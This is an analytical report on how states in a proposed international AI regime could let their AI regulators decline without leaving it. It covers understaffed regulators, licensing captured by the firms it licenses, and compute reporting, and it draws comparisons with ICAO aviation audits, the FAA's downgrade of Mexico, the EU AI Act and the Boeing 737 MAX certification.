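# How members of an international AI regime could backslide without openly defecting

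## What members would promise, and what counts as backsliding

An international AI regime is a set of international rules on advanced artificial intelligence, together with a body that checks whether member states keep them. No binding regime with inspections exists yet. Researchers have published detailed designs for one, and most leave much of the daily work to national governments, which would license developers, count chips and fine firms that break the rules. A government that tired of this work could stop doing it without leaving the regime. It could let its regulator run short of engineers, or approve whatever its largest firm asked for, and keep reporting no problems. This kind of backsliding on AI is a prediction, supported only by analogy with older regimes in aviation, data protection, anti-bribery and finance.

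### Where diplomacy stood in November 2026

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety held by the United Nations and Barbados in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he proposed that it include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help putting these into practice. His list includes no penalties and no inspectors with a right of entry. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline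 will come under his successor.

The two leading AI powers are further apart than the summit's language suggests. In September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported a narrower deal, a US–China channel for handling AI-related incidents. Such a channel does not oblige either government to open a data centre to the other. Chinese and Western researchers have begun joint work on that harder problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih,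 Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two countries could verify each other's commitments.

One remark at Bridgetown suggested a means of enforcement. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued by video that access to markets should depend on firms and states accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration whose signatories include 18 heads of state and government. The older of the two designs below also relies on market access to hold its members together.

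### States supervise, an international body certifies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave them to oversee the firms. The paper borrows this arrangement from civil aviation, among other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each state's system for overseeing its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a state whose oversight falls short.

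To earn a certificate, a state would have to run three kinds of licence:

- **Frontier models**, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. The trigger is the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), with 10²⁴ as an example. The developer would tell the national regulator in advance about its training procedure, data and hardware. The firm or a third party would assess the risks, and the regulator would have the technical means to check that the project really ran on the hardware named.
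- **AI firms** that train models with more than a certain amount of compute (processing power). The licence would depend on their security and their record of compliance, among other things.
- **Data centres** above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Operators would account for all such chips they bought, refuse service to unlicensed firms and report customers who train frontier models.

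The IAIO would then check whether the state had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest judging enforcement by its results. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering, does this when it rates countries on eleven "immediate outcomes".

The certificate would be worth having because certified states would refuse imports with AI from an uncertified state anywhere in the supply chain, and could also refuse to export chips to that state. In a stricter version, a state has to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it can qualify. Enforcement then happens by default, and a government that wants to spare an ally has to gather support for changing the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of one key market could set off a cascade that returned the regime to the looser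 version or ended it.

The scheme leaves much of the regulation to states, largely to protect developers' secrets. Anyone judging whether a frontier model is safe will probably have to see the algorithms and training techniques that its developer most wants to protect, and a domestic regulator at least keeps that knowledge within the country. A small state that cannot build a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still have to impose the penalties itself. The scheme does not cover AI that a government builds for its military or intelligence services.

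### Foreign monitors watch the chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for parties that distrust each other. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their treaty would put the United States and China on an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body under the council would do the daily work.

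Under the draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and give access to the code and data, and on-site inspectors representing both the United States and China must approve it in writing. Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. These limits are severe, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025.

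Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be housed in a facility that the state has declared, under continuous on-site verification. States submit a register of these clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The figure of 16 fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed, in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster just under the limit could cross the reporting line of 10²² operations in about 7.3 days, but would need about two years to cross the forbidden line of 10²⁴. The IAIO design looks much looser on the same arithmetic. A data centre with just under 1,000 H100s would need no licence and could pass 10²⁴ in about twelve days. Trager and colleagues offered both of their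 numbers only as examples, but the gap shows how much would depend on the developer coming forward.

Limits on training compute alone would not contain AI capabilities for long, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would match one that takes 27 times as much compute today. They therefore also propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. Each national government must create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers working near the banned areas, punishes those who do banned research, and gives people who stumble on a forbidden result a secure way to report it.

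### What each design leaves open

A member could stop doing its share in five main ways, and the two designs expose different parts of the work to them.

| Form of backsliding | IAIO design (Trager and colleagues) | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator keeps its mandate but loses the staff, money, powers or independence to use it | Wide open, since national regulators do nearly all the supervision | Partly open: the research agency and much of the search for small clusters are domestic |
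| Licensing comes to serve the licensed firms | Wide open, since the state grants all three licences | Mostly closed for training, where foreign inspectors approve runs; open for research |
| Compute reports lose coverage or accuracy | Open: operators report to their own regulator, and international chip tracking is optional | Mostly closed at declared sites; open for chips outside them |
| Large training runs go undeclared | Open, unless the home regulator looks for them | Open, though other members may look for them too |
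| Rules go unenforced against domestic firms | Wide open: penalties stay with the home state even where the IAIO monitors | Open mainly for the research ban |

The draft agreement leaves fewer ways to backslide, but it still needs willing governments. Scher and colleagues admit that gathering chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country sets out to undermine its own search for them. The research agency is also a weak point, because its officials would have to build relationships with the same people they might later punish, and regulators in that position often come to share the views of those they regulate. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), and its proactive decisions require consensus. As drafted, this would apparently let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the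 other with only what its intelligence services could find.

### Four conditions

A member of an AI regime is backsliding when four things are true of it:

1. It once met a duty under the regime.
2. It now meets that duty less well, and the decline has lasted.
3. It is still a member.
4. It professes to comply.

The first condition makes early audits valuable, because nobody can show a decline in the regime's tenth year without a baseline from its first years. How long a decline must last depends on the duty. Under the 90-day register in the draft agreement, one late filing is a lapse, while four in a row without explanation look like a decline. Audits of a whole regulatory system would presumably happen less often, and it might take a second bad result to confirm the first.

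A decline can count as backsliding whatever the motive. Writers on Hungary and Poland usually treat backsliding as deliberate, since governments there set out to weaken the courts. This report leaves motive out because an outsider can count a regulator's engineers years before anyone can prove what a minister intended. Leaving it out also means that a member can backslide by failing to expand supervision as the industry grows. Suppose a regulator with forty engineers supervises three frontier developers well. If the number of developers grows to fifteen and the staff stays at forty, the member has backslid, because supervision has become worse even though nobody has cut anything.

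### Hard cases

**A poor state that never had the capacity** to meet its obligations is out of compliance from the first day, but it is not backsliding, because it never complied. If it accepts the IAIO's monitoring service and for some years penalises the firms that the monitors report, it has met a duty. It would be backsliding if it later started to file the reports away unread.

**Members may relax a rule together.** The European Union's AI Act, for comparison, set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until December 2027 at the latest for most such systems, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission cannot change the dates by itself. The European Parliament and the Council of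 member states must both adopt an amending regulation, which then applies to all member states alike.

Such a delay, even if unwise, is not backsliding by a member, because no government drops below a standard that still binds the others. The duties also had not begun to apply when the Commission proposed the delay, so nobody had a record of meeting them. It would be backsliding if a single government told its regulator to ignore high-risk rules that were legally in force.

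An AI regime would need a lawful route of this sort because FLOP thresholds go out of date. In the draft agreement, the head of the Technical Body can change them immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Two governments could therefore loosen the limits for every member. That might do more damage than one member's backsliding, but it would be a change in the duty rather than a failure to meet it.

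**A good-faith dispute over wording.** This is the most awkward case, because a backsliding government will often claim to be in such a dispute. The draft agreement's wording leaves room for that claim. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and must not permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI may be too broad. Since the wording won't settle who is sincere, members have to judge by conduct. A government acting in good faith announces its reading and submits it to the Technical Body, which has a division for such questions, or to the dispute process that the parties accept when they join. It applies the same reading to firms it has no wish to protect, and it changes its practice if the ruling goes against it. A reading deserves much less credit if the government first offers it after inspectors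 have found a problem at a favoured firm.

**An announced withdrawal** is open defection, and so is a declared refusal to follow the rules by a state that remains a member. If a government backslides quietly for years and then leaves, the four conditions apply to the years before it gave notice.

Both designs penalize states that leave. A state outside the IAIO system would lose export markets and perhaps its supply of chips. The draft agreement lets non-members own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence only under supervision, and members could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a dangerous project. These penalties are meant to keep states in, but they also give a government that no longer believes in the rules a reason to remain a member on paper. Such a government will probably let its compliance decline quietly if the consequences would be milder or slower than those of leaving.

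### Why states fall short

Whether a regime should respond to declining compliance with help or punishment depends on the cause, which scholars have debated since the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, hold that states tend to keep their treaties because governments negotiate agreements that suit them, and because following a settled rule takes less effort than recalculating their interests at every turn. They argue that deliberate violation is the exception, and that most shortfalls come from ambiguous language, limited capacity, and the time that promised social and economic changes take. They recommend managing the problem through reporting, clarification and technical help, and regard sanctions as costly and seldom effective.

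Trager and colleagues describe one such case from aviation. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, other countries donated courses, and the country resolved its serious safety concern.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepting that compliance is high but disputing what it proves. States choose which treaties to sign, and many treaties require little more than the signatories would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Compliance with a shallow agreement is easy, so it is little evidence of what would happen under a deep one. They reason that a government keeps its promise as long as the gain from breaking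 it is smaller than the loss it expects in return. Deeper duties raise that gain, so the expected punishment has to rise as well.

Applied to AI, the first view predicts that compliance will fall short mainly where duties are vague or states lack engineers, and that it will improve once those states get rulings and money. Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building would then be one of the better safeguards against backsliding. On the second view, a framework of basic transparency requirements could win near-perfect compliance within a year or two, but that would be no evidence that the same states would honour a ban on large training runs. The draft agreement is very deep in this sense. Its limits would most constrain the United States and China, which have plenty of engineers and the most to gain from cheating. Trager and colleagues agree with Downs on this point at least.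 They base their design on trade restrictions and cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

Incapacity explains backsliding less well than it explains non-compliance in general, because a state that once met a duty had the means to do so at the time. Those means can become inadequate, and in AI this could happen quickly, as models multiply and regulators lose engineers to the firms they supervise. But a government that wants to keep up can ask for help, and its response to an offer of help is evidence of why it fell behind. Chayes and Chayes have the better account of a member whose supervision recovers once the money and clarifications arrive, while Downs and colleagues have the better account of a rich state that has the budget but leaves the posts empty.

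## A national AI regulator that loses the capacity to regulate

A government can hollow out a regulator by leaving its posts empty for years, without changing the law that created it. A hollowed-out regulator keeps its name, its legal powers and its seat at international meetings, but has too few people to check what developers tell it.

This loss of capacity would damage the IAIO design most. Trager and colleagues list rapid response to violations as one advantage of domestic regulators over an international inspectorate, but a regulator without engineers will miss many violations. It could still issue licences, and other members would keep importing AI products based on its state's certificate.

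### Six ways to lose capacity

A regulator's budget can fall behind its growing workload without being cut. An outsider can check for this by comparing the regulator's grant in the published national budget with the number of firms it supervises. *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) reported that Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and doubted that they would put AI regulation ahead of public services. A general shortage of money is an innocent explanation for underfunding, but it fits less well if the AI regulator loses a third of its grant while the medicines agency loses a tenth. Zenner also gave a less innocent explanation, that governments investing heavily in AI companies do not want to enforce rules against them.

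Funding does not help a regulator that cannot fill its posts. If a government publishes both the number of authorised posts and the number of staff in place, anyone can work out the vacancies. Technical posts need to be counted separately, because an authority can hire plenty of lawyers and still be unable to test a model. New regulators will have vacancies whatever their governments intend, and Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build up capacity. An empty post in the second year is therefore weak evidence of backsliding, but one in the eighth year is more worrying if an engineer once held it and nobody has replaced them.

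Low pay probably explains many of the vacancies. According to Zenner, countries that already struggle to fund their data protection agencies are losing technical staff to companies that pay far more. An observer could measure the gap from public salary scales and the companies' job advertisements, and could often find out where departing engineers went from their online profiles. But civil-service pay scales usually cover many agencies, and most are older than the AI industry, so low pay is weaker evidence of neglect than a government's refusal to pay specialists more when it has the legal power to do so.

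A government can also fill every post but weaken the authority through the people it appoints. The evidence for this is in the published job requirements, the appointee's career, and the date the previous head left. But an appointee without technical training may be either a political loyalist or a competent manager with expert deputies. In a small country, most people who understand frontier models may have worked for the firms that build them, which is a legitimate reason to appoint someone without that expertise.

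Formal independence is just as hard to judge. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially. Yet Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, according to a country table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Ireland's enterprise minister is the country's single point of contact under the Act, but a National AI Office was due to take over that role by August 2026. A minister's name in the table could therefore mean political control or a temporary arrangement.

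When a country splits the mandate among many bodies, the split is visible in the law that designates them. Kroet (2025), in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance*, reported that Ireland's list included its central bank and its media regulator. Splitting the mandate has a good rationale, since a central bank knows more about credit scoring than a new AI agency would. It is also the normal arrangement. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 72 bodies in 30 European countries and found that two thirds of the countries spread enforcement across existing regulators. The number of bodies depends on which regulators are counted. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much larger figure because its list includes product-safety regulators of every kind.

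Splitting the work among agencies does have costs. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that national officials described differing structures and limited capacity when they discussed cross-border enforcement in March 2026. The trouble would be worse for frontier models, because 15 engineers in one agency can form a team to test a model but probably could not if each worked in a different agency. Splitting would look like hollowing if a government broke up a team that was already doing this work.

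Finally, a regulator can lose the power to demand information. Market surveillance authorities in the EU are allowed to see a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Without such access a regulator has to take the developer's word, however many engineers it employs. Outsiders can check for this loss by reading amendments to the statute and court rulings that narrow it, and by asking how many formal demands the regulator made each year and how many firms refused. Losing the power is not always backsliding, because a court may have good grounds in privacy law for limiting it, or it may have moved to another authority. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that its own AI Office should supervise AI built into very large online platforms, a change that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of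 the AI Act*, describes as further centralisation. National regulators would have less work under that plan, but the AI would still be supervised.

### The EU's late start

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a test of this for AI. National authorities supervise AI systems, including high-risk ones, while only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. By 2 August 2025, each of the 27 member states had to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale.

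Most member states missed the deadline. *Portugal is not alone* (ECO News, 2025) reports that a month later the Commission's official list had seven countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. France and Germany were not on it. The EU's AI Board, where the member states coordinate, postponed its September meeting because so many were behind. Italy was the only country added in the next seven months, and in mid-April 2026 the national decisions for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final adoption.

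The Commission's April list is a poor measure of who has a regulator, because it names contact points and lags behind national law. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority, 12 that were partway there and six that had designated none. Only five countries are in both the institute's nine and the Commission's eight. Finland, for example, had a supervision law in force from January but was not on the Commission's list. Latvia was on the list, though the institute found only a ministry report recommending which bodies should be designated.

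Even a country with both authorities in place may have gaps. The institute counts Denmark among its nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. A year later, the Danish digital ministry said it was still working out who would supervise the Act's new transparency rules, which require labels on deepfakes, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Presumably the 2025 law covered only part of the Act. The previous government's bill to settle the matter lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. The chair of the country's Data Ethics Council objected that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Germany was also late, by almost a year. Its federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), took up its role on 29 July, the day the German law came into force.

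Creating a regulator late breaks the rules, and the Commission may open infringement proceedings over it. The delay is not backsliding, though, because supervision that has not begun cannot decline. An election or a crowded parliamentary calendar can explain a late start, but would hardly explain why an established regulator lost half its engineers. A late start does delay the baseline for judging any later decline.

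In June 2025 Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, wrote to the member states about their duties under the AI Act. In the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, he asked each state to report on the money and staff of its authorities, "with an assessment of their adequacy". These reports would provide a baseline, and a series of them would be the best record anywhere of AI regulators losing capacity. Journalists and researchers could request them. Because the states would be assessing themselves, the staff numbers would be more useful than the judgments of adequacy.

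### How aviation audits regulators

ICAO has audited the quality of national civil aviation regulators since 1 January 1999. Delegates at its 1992 assembly had raised concerns that some states seemed unable to oversee safety, according to the reference entry *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. The auditors check whether a state has "effectively and consistently implemented" eight critical elements of safety oversight, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*.

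The left-hand column below lists the elements as summarised in another reference entry, *Safety Oversight*. The right-hand column gives a possible AI equivalent for each.

| ICAO's critical element | A counterpart for an AI regulator |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that creates the regulator and its penalties |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules on training runs, testing and security |
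| 3. State aviation system and oversight functions | A funded authority with a clear remit |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel and training | Engineers who can evaluate frontier models |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Test suites, computing power to run them, incident data |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval | Licences for models, firms and data centres |
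| 7. Surveillance | Checks on firms after they have their licences |
| 8. Resolution of safety concerns | Following each problem until the firm fixes it |

A regulator that has lost its capacity to regulate would probably still score well on the first two elements, which concern written law, but not on the fourth, seventh and eighth. Similarly, the Financial Action Task Force rates a country's laws separately from their results.

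ICAO condenses the audit into a score called "effective implementation", which its *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, covering 2019 to 2021, calls a widely accepted metric. The score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that the state answers satisfactorily. It can stay high even when one part of a regulator's work has collapsed. Suppose an AI audit had 200 questions, 25 for each element, and a regulator with a perfect score stopped inspecting firms altogether. It would fail the 25 questions on surveillance and still score 87.5%. An AI regime that copied the score would need to publish it for each element separately.

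ICAO has a separate warning for urgent cases, the "significant safety concern". Auditors raise one when a state lets an airline or other operator use a licence without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The concern that foreign experts helped the Kyrgyz Republic resolve was a significant safety concern. In AI, the equivalent might be a regulator that lets a developer keep its licence after it fails a required security test.

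ICAO used to audit states in fixed rounds. Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, covering 2022 to 2024, marks ten years of what it calls continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring is useful when a regulator may be losing capacity, because many engineers can leave between two audits.

### Mexico's downgrade

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also makes its own assessments of other countries' regulators against ICAO standards, and puts each country in one of two categories. Countries in Category 1 meet the standards. A country is in Category 2 if its laws are inadequate, or if its regulator is deficient in an area such as technical expertise, trained staff, record keeping or inspection.

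In May 2021 the FAA lowered Mexico's safety rating from Category 1 to Category 2. It had found that Mexico's ability to oversee its airlines fell short of ICAO's standards, according to the Associated Press' *FAA restores Mexico aviation to highest safety rating* (2023). The magazine Airways puts the number of problems at 12, but the FAA never detailed them, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*. So the public could not tell whether Mexico's regulator had too few inspectors, too little money or outdated rules.

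The penalty fell on Mexico's airlines, although their existing flights to the United States continued. For 28 months they could not add US routes, fly existing ones more often or switch to larger aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Restores Mexico's Safety Rating, Enabling Transborder Expansion For Mexican Airlines*. US airlines also could not sell tickets under their own flight codes on Mexican-operated flights, which hurt partnerships between carriers. Holmes (2023), in *Mexico's Airlines Safety Upgrade*, puts the industry's losses at more than $1 billion, but that figure comes from commentary for investors and is best treated as rough.

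The FAA also helped Mexico's civil aviation agency fix the problems. Under technical assistance agreements, it provided expertise and resources and sent a team of safety experts several times, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexico returned to Category 1 on 14 September 2023.

Mexico's case fits the four conditions for backsliding fairly well. The country had met the standard, then stopped meeting it for more than two years, and it stayed in ICAO throughout. The case also partly supports both sides of the argument between Chayes and Downs. Mexico received the engineers and advice that Chayes and Chayes would recommend, but along with a penalty that gave Mexican airlines a strong financial reason to want a better regulator. We can't tell from this one case which mattered more.

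The FAA acted on the quality of supervision without waiting for a crash, and an AI regime could likewise downgrade a state before one of its models caused a disaster. The FAA's leverage would be harder to copy, because Mexican airlines depend on the US market far more than the United States depends on them. If the weak regulator were American, other countries would have to refuse products that their own companies use every day, and probably few would. Secrecy would be easier to fix, because an AI regime could publish how many inspectors a state lacks without revealing anything about its firms' models.

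### When a small regulator is a good one

Staff numbers can be a misleading measure of a regulator's capacity. Forty engineers with good tools may supervise AI developers better than two hundred generalists, and a regulator that uses AI to read safety reports may need fewer people every year. If a regime treated every fall in headcount as backsliding, it would penalise governments for being efficient.

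A regulator's headcount is more informative when compared with its workload. Suppose a regulator has 40 engineers and reviews ten frontier models a year, which gives it four engineers per review. If eight engineers leave and the number of models rises to 30, headcount has fallen by only a fifth, but the regulator now has about one engineer per review. The mix of skills matters too, since losing the only two people who can test whether a model would help someone build biological weapons would barely change a total of 40. Better tools could make up for part of such a decline, but a regulator that claims this should be able to name them.

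The other way to check a regulator's capacity is to look at the work it produces. The Commission's AI Office is a useful example, although it is an EU body rather than a national one and its staff is, if anything, growing. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information on safety, security and copyright (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has evidently been able to start work with a team of that size.

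Checking the companies' answers, however, takes more work than sending the letters, and the unit has roughly one person for each company. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that tight staffing and budgets had hampered enforcement of the Act, and that the office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people. The newsletter also quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Zenner advises Voss, so their complaints are not fully independent.

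Better indicators over several years would be the number of models a regulator tested itself, the share of reported incidents it investigated, and the time it took to get faults fixed. If staff numbers shrink but these indicators hold steady, the regulator has probably become more efficient; if they worsen too, it is probably losing its capacity to regulate. A drop in faults found is harder to interpret, because firms may have become more careful. Outside experts could settle that by re-examining a random sample of the models the regulator had approved. To protect developers' secrets, they might have to work from the regulator's files in its offices and take no material away.

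## Licensing that comes to serve the licensed firms

A regulator with many good engineers can still grant licences that it should refuse. Its managers may overrule the engineers, or the engineers may have come to judge risk much as the applicant does. Counting staff and vacancies would not reveal either problem. The risk is especially high under the IAIO design, because the same government taxes a developer and decides whether to license its models, and other members see little more than the final decision.

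### From application to renewal

Suppose a developer in an IAIO member state files plans to train and release a new frontier model, and the regulator decides how closely to review them. A lighter review makes sense if the model is an update to one that already has a licence, because engineers have already examined most of it. The developer therefore has a reason to call every new model an update. A friendly regulator could accept that label even if the new model took ten times as much compute to train as the licensed one.

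The next step is risk evaluation, which Trager and colleagues would let the firm or a third party carry out. Their design therefore allows the regulator to rely on the firm's own tests. The regulator can still check those tests by repeating a sample of them or asking for the raw results. If it gives up both checks, it has to take the firm's word for the results.

A regulator can also cut back the tests. Dropping a whole subject, such as cyberattacks, would attract attention, but putting less effort into each subject probably would not. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts would produce at least one success 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), while ten would produce one only 40% of the time. A regulator that went from a hundred attempts to ten would therefore miss the danger 60% of the time, but it could call the change streamlining, and its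 reports would still cover every subject.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The regulator might require the developer to guard the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) and to report serious incidents within three days. The developer might then say that its new security system will take another six months and ask to release the model in the meantime. Waiving the security condition once may be reasonable, but if the regulator waives it for every release, it remains in every licence and has no effect.

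An exemption goes further and removes a model, or a whole class of models, from the licensing rules. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the compute threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Opponents of those changes could read the draft law and argue against it. But a regulator with discretion over exemptions could exempt a single firm by a letter that opponents might never see.

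By the time the licence comes up for renewal, hospitals and banks may depend on the model, so a refusal would hurt many people besides the developer. Users may also have found ways around the model's safeguards that nobody knew about at the first review. Somebody has to look at the model again if the licence lapses unless the regulator renews it, but not if the licence continues unless the regulator objects.

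### When leniency amounts to capture

All of these decisions have legitimate uses, and an outsider could rarely tell from a single one whether it reflected favouritism or good sense. Theories of regulatory capture offer some help. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something industries seek, because a government can subsidise them and keep out their rivals. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise easily, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over. On this theory, established AI developers would welcome expensive licences, and a captured regulator might be harsh with start-ups and gentle with the largest firms.

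Later research also covers rules that are too weak, and capture can happen without any bargain between firms and politicians. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes fast, firms know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the dominant firms. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel writes that regulators may need to be close to frontier developers to anticipate new risks, but that they risk "informational capture" if private firms become the only judges of what is true. Borrowing staff from industry builds expertise but raises the same worry.

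Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to provide:

1. a definition of the public interest, open to challenge, against which to judge the policy;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and that its action plausibly caused a good part of it.

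For the regulator that went from a hundred attempts to ten, the first element is met if the licensing law forbids models that give serious help to people building biological weapons. The lower chance of catching such a model meets the second. Meeting the third would take evidence such as a letter in which the developer asked for the change, along with reasons to doubt other explanations, such as that the regulator adopted a better test that needs fewer attempts.

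The third element is usually the hardest to prove and is sometimes missing. A minister who wants a national AI champion may tell the regulator to treat it leniently before the firm has asked for anything. This is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, although the licences may be just as bad. For an AI regime, it would still be backsliding if licensing had once been sound and the decline lasted. The cause matters more when members choose a remedy, because banning officials from taking industry jobs would do little to stop such a minister.

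### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

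Experts mentioned agenda-setting, such as the claim that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, in 15 interviews. They mentioned advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine. The status of technical experts and executives came up in seven, as did influence through the media. The counts reflect what the experts thought important, which may differ from what changed policy. The table could also have prompted some answers.

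Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed firms using AI rules against competitors, as Stigler predicted. One interviewee thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly applied when a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviewees said less about enforcement, probably because the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

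Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious readings of privacy and copyright law. Firms most often justified themselves by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

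Birhane and colleagues call for the public to treat capture as an emergency, but also say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Many of the study's instances would probably fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because a firm that breaks copyright law, for example, has not necessarily influenced a regulator. Both studies are more useful as lists of what to look for than as evidence about licensing. Aviation is the best source for a detailed record of how a regulator handled one firm's application.

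### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose and managed the roughly 1,500 of its own employees who checked its aircraft against FAA rules. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and review new or safety-critical designs itself.

The FAA moved far from that plan with the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The work it first kept and later handed over included safety documents on MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot.

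MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the model before the FAA did on 13 March.

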